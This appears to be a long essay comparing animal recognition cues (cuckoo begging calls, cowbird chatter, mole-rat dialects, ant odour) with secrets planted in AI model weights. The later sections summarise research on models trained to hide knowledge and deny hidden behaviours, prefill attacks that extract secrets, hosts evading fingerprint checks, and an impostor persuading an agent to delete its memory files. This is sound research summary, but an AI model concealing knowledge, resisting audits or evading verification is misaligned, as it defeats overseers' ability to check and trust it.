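If parents were always that strict, it would be hard to explain why so many Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos survive. The cuckoos may learn the brood's note in the nest. They hatch with a roughly correct call and can vary it, so parents that fed closer matches more would guide them towards the correct note, as the thornbills did. The thornbill experiment did not compare individual broods, so it cannot show whether this happens. Recording cuckoos repeatedly in fairy-wren nests would show whether each one's call moves towards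 its own foster mother's B element, and how many days that takes.

A cuckoo chick may not need to match the learned call closely. Female red-backed fairy-wrens seemed to apply a threshold, and Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues infer that it excludes only very dissimilar calls. Begging calls in this species also differ only partly from nest to nest, so an outsider's call is more likely to pass by chance.

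A loose standard makes sense for the parents because their own chicks copy the note imperfectly. Parents that required a very close match would reject more cuckoos, but also more of their own young.

Cuckoos are common in some years and rare in others. Sonia Kleindorfer suggested to National Geographic that this may be partly because local wrens get better or worse at recognising their own notes, or cuckoos at mimicking them. But much of the variation has a simpler explanation. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos are nomadic and do not return to breed where they hatched, and *Breeding site and host selection by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, Chalcites basalis* found that parasitism rates depended on spring rainfall and the number of hosts in the area.

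### When the wrong note is worth acting on

A parent that hears the wrong note cannot be sure the chick is a cuckoo, because wren chicks sometimes copy the call badly. How strongly it should suspect a cuckoo depends on how reliable the call is and how common cuckoos are.

Suppose the begging call fails to match in 80% of nests with a cuckoo and in 10% of nests with the parents' own brood. These rates are invented, but the parasitism rates are realistic. *Superb Fairy-wrens (Malurus cyaneus) increase vigilance near their nest* (Feeney and Langmore, 2015) reports that between 0% and 37% of nests had a cuckoo egg, depending on the season, based on 1,297 nests at Campbell Park in Canberra from 1999 to 2013.

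Among 1,000 nests in a year when 5% have a cuckoo, 40 of the 50 cuckoo chicks and 95 of the 950 wren broods would give a call that does not match the learned one. A parent that hears a mismatch would therefore have a cuckoo in 40 of 135 cases, or about 30% of the time. In a year when 37% of nests have a cuckoo, that chance rises to about 82%.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if every parent abandoned its nest on hearing a mismatch. It uses the same invented values as before: three fledglings from an undisturbed brood and one from a replacement nest. Abandoning a cuckoo gains the parent one fledgling, and abandoning a wren brood loses it two.

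| Nests with a cuckoo | Cuckoos with a mismatch | Wren broods with a mismatch | Chance that a mismatch means a cuckoo | Change in fledglings per 1,000 nests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% | −200 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | −150 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 0 |
| 37% | 296 | 63 | 82% | +170 |

With these values, acting on the call alone helps the wrens only when cuckoos are in more than a fifth of nests. Different error rates or a different value for a second nest would change this threshold, but any fixed rule would still help the wrens at Campbell Park in some years and hurt them in others.

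The wrens' rule for rejecting chicks appears to be flexible. Feeney and Langmore note that the wrens suppress rejection in years when the population has no cuckoos. In such a year, any chick whose call doesn't match is still a wren, so a parent could only lose by rejecting it.

To adjust in this way, the wrens need to judge the current risk, and seeing an adult cuckoo is a good guide. Taylor, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) report in *Perch proximity does not predict the probability of cuckoo parasitism* that Campbell Park has at least two cuckoo territories, which up to three females may visit in a year. Each female stays at a breeding site for only two to eight weeks, so the risk can change within a season when a single bird arrives or leaves.

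Feeney and Langmore found that the wrens respond quickly to a cuckoo near the nest. The researchers placed a freeze-dried cuckoo two metres from each of 15 nests for five minutes, and a freeze-dried honeyeater, a harmless bird of similar size, near 15 others. The wrens had almost finished building, and the real cuckoos had not yet arrived. Wrens that saw the freeze-dried cuckoo then spent much more time within ten metres of the nest, and still stayed closer than usual the next day. The honeyeater made no significant difference.

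The experiment measured how closely the wrens guarded the nest, not whether they later rejected a chick. It showed that one brief sighting of a cuckoo changes their behaviour for at least a day. Wrens that have never met a cuckoo ignore it until they learn from others what it is, and then they may remember it for years. A population that has gone a long time without cuckoos could therefore be slow to notice that the risk has returned.

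Combining the call with a second cue, whether the chick is alone, also reduces false alarms. Suppose that one wren brood in ten shrinks to a single chick, and that these chicks copy the note as well as any others. In the 5% year, about ten of the 95 mismatched wren broods would have only one chick, compared with all 40 of the mismatched cuckoos. A lone chick with the wrong note would be a cuckoo about 81% of the time, so the two cues together would be nearly as informative in a year with few cuckoos as the call alone is in the worst year. This may be how the wrens in the 2003 study abandoned 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos without deserting any of their own broods.

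Researchers have measured recognition errors in other hosts, but with eggs rather than chicks. Eurasian reed warblers err more than 30% of the time when there is a convincing fake egg in the nest, and they too adjust how readily they reject eggs. Weavers err about 15% of the time. Feeney and Langmore point out that weavers and some other hosts that make fewer errors have kept rejecting eggs after a century or more without parasites. Because their defence seldom misfires, keeping it does them little harm, so they have less need to adjust it to the risk of parasitism.

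Fairy-wren chicks can also reduce false alarms by copying the note more accurately. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which superb fairy-wren chicks with more accurate begging calls were less likely to be mistaken for cuckoos. In the example, if 5% of broods are cuckoos, cutting mismatches among wren broods from 10% to 5% would raise the chance that a mismatch means a cuckoo from 30% to 46%.

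Some evidence suggests that chicks copy their mother's call better when cuckoos are more common. Superb fairy-wrens called to their eggs more often after hearing a playback of cuckoo song. At Brisbane, red-backed fairy-wren chicks matched their mothers' calls more closely in years with more cuckoos. It is unclear why, because the females did not call significantly more often in those years. At Cairns, where cuckoos were always rare, the match was the same across years.

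## Learned and inherited recognition cues in other animals

The superb fairy-wren's begging note appears to be a learned cue, meaning one that an animal picks up from particular individuals during its life. An inherited cue develops from an animal's genes, so each generation has it without copying anyone.

A verifier also needs something to compare the cue with, which biologists call a template. An animal may be born with its template or form it from the first individuals it meets. The cue and the template can have different origins, so it helps to ask separately whether each is learned or inherited.

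### Cowbird chatter

Chicks of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, grow up with foster parents of other species, yet they later join cowbird flocks and mate with cowbirds. If they learned to recognize their own species from the birds that raised them, they would court the foster species instead.

Hauber, Russo and Sherman (2001), in *A password for species recognition in a brood-parasitic bird*, proposed that young cowbirds respond to chatter, a loud rattle that females give all year, without having learned it, and then learn the other features of whichever bird makes it. Six-day-old nestlings begged significantly more often at recordings of chatter than at recordings of other birds' sounds. Two-month-old fledglings also approached chatter faster than the calls of other species.

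However, chatter resembles the cowbird's own begging call, so a nestling might prefer chatter because it sounds like the nestling's own call. The preference would then depend on experience, but only of a sound the nestling makes anyway. Burnell and Rothstein (1994), in *Variation in the Structure of Female Brown-headed Cowbird Vocalizations*, note that begging starts at three days old, before nestling songbirds can hear well. They also cite unpublished observations that females raised without hearing other cowbirds still develop chatter. Both chatter and the response to it therefore seem largely inherited.

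*A neural basis for password-based species recognition in an avian brood parasite* (Lynch, Gaglio and colleagues, 2017) reports that young cowbirds showed more brain activity when they heard cowbird chatter than when they heard other species. However, these birds came from cowbird flocks and could already have learned the sound.

Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*, avoided this problem by raising cowbirds by hand, away from adults. They played canary song to seven young males for an hour a day. Three heard chatter straight after the song, and the other four heard a mourning dove's coo. The team used canary song because male cowbirds raised alone already sing somewhat like other cowbirds, which would have made any learning harder to detect. After 30 days, the males in the chatter group sang more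 like canaries than the others, though their copies were poor. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred, which is modest evidence from seven birds.

The team also trained eight young females on two canary songs, one followed by chatter and the other by a coo. Two weeks later, the females' brain responses to the song paired with chatter were more like those of songbirds hearing a familiar song. The females were too young for the researchers to test which males they would choose. Inside Science reported that the animal behaviourist David White, who was sceptical when Hauber first proposed the password hypothesis, found the new results persuasive when combined with his own.

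In these experiments the young cowbird is the verifier, and it uses the chatter to decide whom to learn from. The call identifies only the species. Burnell and Rothstein compared 45 females from across the United States and found no local dialects, since the calls of females less than 50 kilometres apart differed as much as those of females hundreds of kilometres apart. Individual females do sound different, which may help adults tell them apart. The call doesn't strictly separate species either, because shiny cowbirds, a related species, also come to recordings of brown-headed cowbird chatter.

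The chatter that Hauber and colleagues call a password is hardly secret. Lawson, Enos and colleagues (2020) report in *Heterospecific eavesdropping on an anti-parasitic referential alarm call* that red-winged blackbirds react to it about as much as they do to predators' calls. An impostor needs only to produce the sound, as the loudspeaker in effect did when it led young cowbirds to copy a canary. Cowbirds also cannot quickly replace the call. Young cowbirds might not recognize a female with a different chatter, so the call and the response to it would have to change together over many generations.

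### Mole-rat dialects

Naked mole-rats are rodents that live underground in eastern Africa, in colonies with one breeding queen and tens to hundreds of workers. Food is scarce, and they vigorously attack intruders from other colonies, as Science News' *Naked mole-rat colonies speak with unique dialects* describes. Their most common call is the soft chirp, a greeting that other mole-rats answer with their own chirps.

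Barker, Veviurko and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural transmission of vocal dialect in the naked mole-rat*, recorded 36,190 soft chirps from 166 animals in seven captive colonies. They trained a computer program to identify a chirp's colony from features such as pitch, and it did so reliably. The mole-rats could also recognize their own colony's chirps, since they answered recordings from their own colony much more often than recordings from another.

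The mole-rats might have recognised the voices of animals they knew, so the researchers made artificial chirps that fitted a colony's dialect but matched none of its members. The mole-rats again answered more often to the artificial chirps in their home dialect. They also still favoured real home chirps when the test chamber contained bedding that smelled of a foreign colony.

To find out whether pups learn the dialect, the team moved three pups to new colonies. Such moves are difficult to arrange because queens breed rarely and at different times. More than six months later, the program assigned about 96%, 68% and 59% of the three pups' chirps to their foster colonies. Random guessing among the five possible colonies would have given about 20%, while two pups raised in their birth colony scored 99%. The sample is small, and two of the fostered pups may have learned the dialect only partly,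 but inheritance alone cannot explain the result. *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited*, a review of similar evidence, also concludes that relatedness does not drive the change.

The dialect seems to depend partly on the queen. One colony lost two queens in succession during the study, and each time its chirps became more variable and the program recognised them less reliably. The dialect became more uniform again only when a new queen took over. Losing a queen usually sets off fighting as well, so the conflict, rather than her absence, could have disrupted the dialect. *Peaceful queen succession in the naked mole rat* (Abeywardena, Schraibman and colleagues, 2026) describes a captive colony in which the queen's daughters started to breed without violence. Recording the chirps during a succession like that would help separate the two explanations.

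A mole-rat dialect therefore identifies a colony, and a newcomer learns it by growing up there. An adult intruder could probably learn it only by surviving among hostile animals for long enough. Playing a recording or a good synthetic chirp is quicker, and the mole-rats that Barker and colleagues tested answered both. Their answers do not show that they would accept a stranger into the colony. They spent as much time near foreign chirps as near home ones, and the researchers did not test whether a stranger with the right dialect would escape attack.

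A colony cannot make an animal forget a dialect it has learned. It could only make that knowledge outdated by changing the dialect while the animal is away. A change of queen might have this effect if the dialect that forms under the new queen differs from the old one.

### Coots and the first chick to hatch

American coots are waterbirds that often lay eggs in each other's nests. *Knowing your own* (Hubbard, Shizuka and Couch, 2017) reports that about 40% of nests contain at least one foreign egg. Nearly half of all chicks die before they become independent, many from hunger, so a foreign chick takes food that the parents' own young need. Because the foreign chick is also a coot, the parents cannot identify it by its species.

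Hatching order gives coot parents a better clue. A coot lays in another coot's nest only after the owner has started laying, so the owner's eggs have a head start. According to Science News, the first three chicks to hatch typically belong to the owners. Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasitic Chicks*, tested whether parents use these early chicks as a template for recognizing the rest.

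The researchers took hatching eggs from the nests, let them finish in an incubator, and tagged the chicks before returning them. This let the researchers choose which chicks the parents met on the first day. On later days, the parents received both their own chicks and foreign ones.

| Chicks in the nest on the first day | Chicks that survived better |
|---|---|
| The parents' own | The parents' own |
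| Foreign | Foreign |
| Both | Neither |

The second row shows that coots can misimprint, the risk that Lotem described for cuckoo hosts. Learning is low-risk for coots because hatching order rarely misleads them in natural nests. Shizuka pointed out in a UC Santa Cruz news release that cuckoo and cowbird chicks tend to hatch before the host's own, so hosts of those birds cannot use the same rule.

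Coot parents learn to recognize their chicks, but Hubbard and colleagues note that nobody knows which trait the parents use. All the foreign chicks in an experimental nest came from one clutch, and each hatched in its own mesh pouch, so the siblings must have shared the trait without copying it from each other after hatching. The trait may well be inherited, but the mother could also pass it on through the egg, or the embryos could acquire it in her nest.

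The template identifies a family, or at least chicks that resemble the first ones. A foreign chick can be accepted if it hatches early enough to become part of the template, as happened when the researchers put foreign chicks in first. Otherwise, it would need to look or sound enough like the chicks that formed the template.

Coots can withdraw a template more easily than cowbirds can because they form a new one each year, so an error should affect only one season's brood. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) used mathematical models to compare this with other ways of acquiring a template. Differences in breeding success between these methods did not fully explain why coots learn a new template every year. The paper suggests that mating systems and genetics also matter. For instance, a coot that changes partner may have chicks that look different from last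 year's.

### Ant guests that acquire the colony's odour

Ants recognise nestmates mainly by a blend of waxy compounds on their bodies, called cuticular hydrocarbons. Each ant makes these compounds itself, but nestmates also exchange them when they groom and feed each other, which gives the colony a common odour. The blend shifts with diet, nest material and season. A colony's odour is therefore partly inherited and partly acquired, and the acquired part distinguishes the colony from others of the same species.

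Many other animals live in ant nests, and some smell like their hosts. In *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (2011), von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues studied a silverfish, a small wingless insect, that lives with an army ant in Malaysia and steals its food. The silverfish often rubs itself against the ants. To test whether it picks up their odour this way, the researchers coated 60 newly emerged workers with a traceable hydrocarbon and kept them with silverfish, untreated workers and woodlice.

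After three days, the silverfish carried about 45 nanograms of the tracer per square millimetre, compared with 46 on the coated ants and 11 on the untreated workers. Most of the woodlice had none, although the tracer stuck to them readily when the researchers applied it directly. The tracer had therefore spread through close contact rather than simply through being in the nest.

The researchers then separated other silverfish from their hosts. The amount of ant hydrocarbon on them fell from about 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine. When these silverfish went back, the ants attacked them more. Workers seized 26% of those separated for six days and 20% of those separated for nine, compared with 4% of silverfish that had never left.

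Silverfish that spent 24 hours with young ants after their isolation regained much of the ants' odour, and the ants attacked them less than they attacked isolated silverfish without this contact. This is evidence against the possibility that the ants attacked isolated silverfish because isolation had weakened them or given them a strange smell. Isolation did not make the ants hostile to their own workers either, since workers returning after nine days apart met aggression in only five of 2,777 encounters.

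Exposure alone can be enough to steal an acquired cue. The silverfish takes the substance itself, so it does not have to learn anything. A sound is harder to steal because the animal must be able to reproduce it. Cuckoo embryos hear the fairy-wren's note in the egg but mostly fail to reproduce it.

A colony cannot revoke one guest's stolen odour, but the odour is temporary. A silverfish has to keep rubbing against ants to replace what it loses and to keep up with changes in the colony's blend. *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles* similarly reports that, among beetles that live with other army ants, species in constant contact with their hosts match the hosts' odour better than species that meet them less often.

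*Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis* notes that guests may not need to match their host colony completely. The silverfish that von Beeren and colleagues had not isolated carried only about half as much hydrocarbon as the workers, and the ants mostly left them alone.

### How learned and inherited cues can change

A group has to pass a learned cue to each newcomer, and anyone present may learn it too. But neighbouring groups can have different cues, and a group can change its cue within its members' lifetimes. An impostor must be exposed to the current version, either directly or through a recording.

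Animals get an inherited cue through their genes, so it does not have to be delivered separately, much as a secret in an AI model's weights is included in every copy of the file. An animal cannot replace its inherited cue during its life, so impostors have many generations to evolve an imitation.

Von Beeren and colleagues describe how caterpillars of the butterfly *Phengaris rebeli* make compounds that resemble the odour of ant larvae, and how ants carry the caterpillars into the nest. Larvae have a simpler odour than workers, and it is probably much the same in every colony, so one inherited imitation can work wherever the host ant lives. An inherited imitation would be much less useful for matching workers, whose odour varies between colonies and over time.

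The two methods of theft also call for different defences. Ants can evolve to notice small differences between a caterpillar's imitation and their own larvae. Closer inspection is less useful against a silverfish freshly coated in hydrocarbons, because the compounds came from the ants themselves. Von Beeren and colleagues therefore expect evolution to favour ants that stop guests from taking the odour.

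## Secrets trained into model weights

Developers can plant a secret in a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt that users are unlikely to send with a reply that other models are unlikely to give. To test a suspect model, the developer sends it one of the prompts and checks whether it gives the planted reply.

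Most of this work is about enforcing licences. A company that shares its weights may suspect that somebody else's chatbot runs on them, but it can only send the chatbot messages and read the answers. One agent could use the same pairs of messages and answers to check whether another agent runs on a particular model.

Researchers usually call a planted pair a fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would call it a watermark and keep "fingerprint" for traits that nobody planted. Planted pairs and unplanted traits both reveal which model a copy is or descends from, so "planted fingerprint" and "natural fingerprint" are clearer names.

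### Choosing prompts and replies

The easiest prompt to plant is a string of random words. Nobody writes such strings in normal use, so learning one hardly disturbs the model's other abilities, but whoever runs the model can also spot the prompt and refuse to answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary English instead. For each prompt, they had a language model write a sentence starting with one of the 10,000 most common English words. Their prompts are 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. One example is "Documentation is a crucial part of any project, and it's often overlooked until the".

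The reply is harder to choose. A random word would be distinctive, but teaching a model to follow a sensible sentence with nonsense distorts it, and the damage adds up over many pairs. The model's favourite next word does no damage, but other models would probably choose it too. Nasery and colleagues look for a word in between, with a method they call perinucleus sampling:

1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token after the prompt.
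2. A program sorts the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Starting from the top, it adds up the probabilities until they reach 80%. The tokens counted so far form the nucleus.
4. It picks the reply at random from the next three tokens.

In an invented example, the most likely next words are "end" at 50%, "last" at 20%, "very" at 12%, "final" at 5%, "deadline" at 3% and "project" at 2%. The first three add up to 82%, so they form the nucleus, and the reply is "final", "deadline" or "project". In the experiments, the chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% before training.

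Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the total of −log p(reply | prompt) over all the pairs. The total is zero only if the model gives every planted reply with certainty. Training on thousands of odd replies can make a model worse at other tasks, so Nasery and colleagues added two safeguards. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text from the original model. After each training step, the program also averages the new weights with the original ones, counting the originals three times as heavily.

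### How many pairs a model can hold

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs of prompts and replies in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. They report no significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. Earlier methods had planted at most about 100 pairs, and planting more than 256 pairs of ordinary prompts and random replies seriously damaged the model.

The team also compared several ways of planting 1,024 pairs. The last column of the table shows how many pairs still worked after the team fine-tuned the model again on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

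| Replies | Safeguards | Average test score | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Just outside the nucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Just outside the nucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The better replies improve both the score and the survival rate. The safeguards protect the model's abilities by keeping it close to the original, but this also leaves the pairs less firmly learned. An owner who accepts a score about three points lower keeps nearly all the pairs. Models from Google, Mistral and Meta lost about 5% of their original performance when the method was applied.

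An unrelated model may give a planted reply by chance. Since the owner chose each reply at random from three candidates, another model should match it at most a third of the time. If the owner tests M pairs and claims a match when at least m replies match the planted ones, the chance of a false claim is at most exp(−2(m − M/3)²/M). With M = 100 and m = 60, this is less than one in a million. The actual chance should be even lower, because most of the other models that Nasery and colleagues checked gave the planted reply less than 10% of the time.

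### Why each pair works only once

A test reveals the secret to whoever runs the model. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a white paper from the company Sentient, proposes that testers pose as ordinary customers and send planted prompts to a service that has licensed a model. If the service gives a planted reply but has no record of permission for that request, the company has evidence of unlicensed use. But to make the accusation it has to disclose the prompt and reply, and the host can then stop the model from giving that reply. The proposal therefore allows each prompt only one use.

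This is why the number of pairs matters. If each check takes ten pairs, a model with 24,576 pairs allows about 2,450 checks, enough for one a day for almost seven years. At that rate, 100 pairs would last ten days.

The same limit would apply to agents that used planted pairs to recognise each other, because anyone who recorded a test could replay the reply. Each pair is therefore like a one-time password, which the verifier crosses off a list after use. As with any shared password, a dishonest verifier could misuse the remaining pairs.

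### Natural fingerprints

Models also differ in ways that nobody planned. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked four models to choose an African animal from a list of six, 20 times each. GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi-K2.6 always chose the lion. Claude-Sonnet-5 chose the elephant 18 times, and Gemini-3.7-Flash chose the zebra 17 times.

A website can put such questions to a visiting agent instead of the usual test for telling humans from bots, then compare the answers with the habits it has recorded for each model. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues identified the right model out of 25 with 99.0% average accuracy. They also tested four widely used agent programs with seven models each, and identified the model 99.7% of the time after 30 answers.

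An agent's habits can also identify its model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents small tasks designed to show whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from a temporary failure, and what they did when a test contradicted the written requirements. Across 24 models, the method identified the correct model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools).

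Those figures are for agents running on one of the 24 known models. When the test included unfamiliar models from the same families, accuracy fell to about 80%. The researchers also had to record each model's habits separately for each harness. A verifier on the open internet would often face both difficulties, since it is unlikely to have records for every model and harness.

Natural fingerprints need no training and can help catch copies. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 model that turned out to be an uncredited derivative of another model. Public testing of its answers eventually led to its withdrawal.

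However, anyone who can query a model can record its natural fingerprint, so the fingerprint is not a recognition secret. Yan and colleagues present their method as something an attacker might use to identify a model and choose a trick that works on it. Others can also imitate the fingerprint. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to reproduce the fingerprint of a better one. For a verifier trying to detect impostors, natural fingerprints are therefore more like the visible traits that cuckoos mimic than like a password.

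### Secrets in prompts and memory files

An operator can also put a secret in the instructions that precede each conversation, or in a memory file that the model reads when it starts. The weights do not change, and only the instances that receive the text have the secret. A company could give it to the instance that pays invoices and withhold it from the one that answers questions from the public. The operator can replace the secret with a quick edit, whereas replacing one stored in the weights requires more training and a new weights file for everyone who uses the old one.

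A written secret is also easy to lose or reveal. Anyone who can read the prompt or the file can learn the secret. In the chat-server test by Shapira and colleagues, an impostor persuaded an agent to delete its memory files. Fine-tuning the secret into the weights protects it from that kind of accident.

A verifier that sees only a model's replies may be unable to tell whether a secret is stored in the weights or in the prompt. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a hidden fact, such as the user's gender, without disclosing it. They also put the same fact in the prompts of the original models, which had not had this training. Both versions did about equally well on tasks that required the fact. Someone who knows a planted pair could therefore write it into the prompt of an unrelated model, which would probably pass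 the test.

### What a correct reply proves

Correct replies to several unused prompts are good evidence that the answers came from the weights trained with the secret, or from weights derived from them. This evidence settles a licensing dispute fairly well, but an agent deciding whether to trust another agent usually needs different information.

Every instance started from the same file gives the same reply, so the reply does not show which instance answered. It also does not show who runs the model, because the reply is the same for the owner, a licensed customer and someone with a stolen file. An agent could give the reply without having the weights, by forwarding the prompt to a service that has them and passing back the answer.

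A correct reply is also poor evidence of how the model will behave. Designers want planted pairs to survive fine-tuning so that a licensee can't erase them by accident, but fine-tuning can also change what a model will do. A copy retrained to deceive its users may still give every planted reply, and more durable pairs make this more likely.

Wang and colleagues draw similar distinctions for natural fingerprints. Evidence about a model's family does not establish its exact version, and evidence about either one does not show how a service handled a particular request. They add that similar behaviour does not prove that two models have the same weights.

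An owner can make the evidence more specific by planting different pairs in each licensed copy. The replies then identify the customer who received the file, though still not the instance. Customers could try to defeat this by working together. Three of them, for example, could send every message to all three of their copies and refuse to reply whenever the answers differ, since the prompt may be a planted one.

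Nasery and colleagues dealt with this by making the sets of pairs overlap. In one simulation with 2,048 copies, they gave each copy a random 24.3% of the pairs. Any three copies have about 1.4% of the pairs in common, or roughly 29 out of 2,048 pairs. Comparing the three copies does not expose these shared pairs, because all three give the same replies. The owner gives each copy a point for every reply that matches one of its pairs, and accuses the customer whose copy has the highest score. With more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy, this nearly always identified at least one of the three customers.

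### How a planted secret leaks

A secret can leak without the weights file going anywhere, most simply when someone gets the model to write it out. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on invented 16-character strings, much like ordinary passwords, each tied to a project name. The models are then trained to refuse requests for the strings, and auditors search for prompts that still produce them, either directly or in a simple encoding. One successful prompt proves that the secret can leak, but failing to find one proves much less because there are always more prompts to try.

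Other experiments use secrets that affect what the model writes. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a particular word without ever writing it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

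Their later paper on eliciting secret knowledge tested more methods on three kinds of model. One kind gave hints about a secret word, and another had learned the user's gender in training but denied knowing it. The third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. Smaller language models then tried to guess each secret.

The most effective methods changed who appeared to be speaking. Testers either wrote the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction, though the gender result is less impressive because a guess would be right half the time. The methods worked less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but they did better when testers asked for it in another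 language.

This suggests that training a model to keep a secret may only teach it to avoid certain answers in certain situations. Changing the situation slightly can reveal the secret, though the methods require more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat window gives.

Someone with access to the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity as it answers. The logit lens, for example, shows which words the model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculations. In tests by Cywiński and colleagues, inspection improved the guesses but was less effective than the best questioning. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activity. In an earlier draft of the paper, inspection had looked much more effective at finding the secret word. The researchers traced this to their narrow training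 data, which had made the secret appear in the model's activity even when the secret was irrelevant. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the data removed that effect.

Inspecting models' internals has since worked well for recovering secret words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes twenty models, each trained to hint at one word and never write it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that such an oracle recovered secret words with an average success rate of 79%. A method that needed no special training reached 73%, and one based on a standard catalogue of internal features reached 51%.

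Developers can train models to resist questioning more firmly. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models trained to have hidden behaviours. Many readily admitted to them at first, but further training against confession made admissions rarer. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an automated investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours when it pushed the models' internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, compared with 42% to 44% without this.

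These results may overstate the risk that an investigator would discover a planted pair. A secret word shapes every hint the model gives, and a hidden behaviour shows up in use, so both leave plenty of clues. A planted pair has almost no effect until the model receives the right prompt. Someone who does not know the prompt has to search for it, and a random 16-character reply is far harder to guess than a gender or a common word.

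However, a model's unusually high confidence when it reproduces memorised text can reveal a planted reply to whoever runs the model. Nasery and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the first token of a hidden fingerprint was enough to make a model reproduce the rest with such confidence. In their own study of hostile hosts, they point out that owners can't simply train the pairs less firmly, because the model then forgets them more easily. The hosts could evade all or nearly all checks for nine of ten fingerprinting methods, and 65% of checks for the tenth, usually with little loss of quality. They only had to keep the replies from reaching the verifier, not remove the secret from the weights.

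### How a planted secret gets lost

Adapting a model may erase a secret unintentionally. In experiments by Nasery and colleagues, more than 60% of 8,192 pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, leaving the owner about 4,900. Fine-tuning on more examples erased more pairs. Mathematical data erased fewer than general instructions did, perhaps because it had less in common with the planted prompts.

People also merge models by averaging their weights, which dilutes anything that only one of them has learned. Nasery and colleagues merged a model containing 1,024 pairs with a version of the same model that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

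| Share of the fingerprinted model in the mix | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

Sometimes the pairs remain in the weights, but the prompts stop producing the planted replies. When the team added standing instructions before each prompt, the model gave only 55% of the replies, down from 99% without them. Including such instructions in the original training raised the figure to 98.5%.

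Other researchers have found the same method much more fragile. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of fingerprint in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. They then altered the model by fine-tuning it on four datasets, by rounding its weights to four bits each to save memory, and by removing half of its weights. They also trained new models on its answers (distillation).

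| What they planted | Fine-tuning runs survived | Rounding | Removing half the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs, by Nasery and colleagues' method | 0 of 4 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Eight private prompts with set replies | 3 of 4 | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Ten prompts with replies chosen by a hash function | 2 of 4 | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| A response to links between several messages | 4 of 4 | Survived | Lost | Lost |
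| Preferred words in maths answers | 1 of 4 | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| Preferred sentence structures in maths answers | 4 of 4 | Survived | Survived | Survived |

The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method. They planted all six with the same general training set-up instead of each designer's original one, which may explain part of the gap between their result for the 1,024 pairs and the 77% that Nasery and colleagues measured. The two teams also used different measures. Nasery and colleagues counted the pairs that survived, while Sun and colleagues recorded only whether the whole test succeeded.

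Results for other methods also vary. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased the fingerprint with hashed replies, although that fingerprint survived two of Sun and colleagues' four runs. KinGuard's own fingerprint survived merging almost intact. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived both rounding and fine-tuning on general and medical data. Researchers tend to find that their own method lasts longest, so owners should test a fingerprint on their own model, with the changes that matter to them, before relying on it.

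Natural fingerprints in a model's internal activity seem to be more durable. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of models the same 200 text samples and scored the similarity of their internal activity from 0 to 1. Models derived from Llama-2-7b scored 0.96 on average against the original, and unrelated models scored 0.24. The method still worked after models were fine-tuned on up to 700 billion tokens or had up to 90% of their weights removed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a newer method of this type also found near-perfect similarity after fine-tuning, while two methods that compare weights directly did worse. But a verifier needs access to a model's internals to use these methods, and a stranger's agent is unlikely to grant that access.

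Distillation is the change most likely to remove planted pairs, because the new model doesn't start from the old model's weights. It learns only from the answers that the old model, called the teacher, gives to a chosen set of prompts. Unless that set includes the secret prompts, the planted replies won't appear in the training data.

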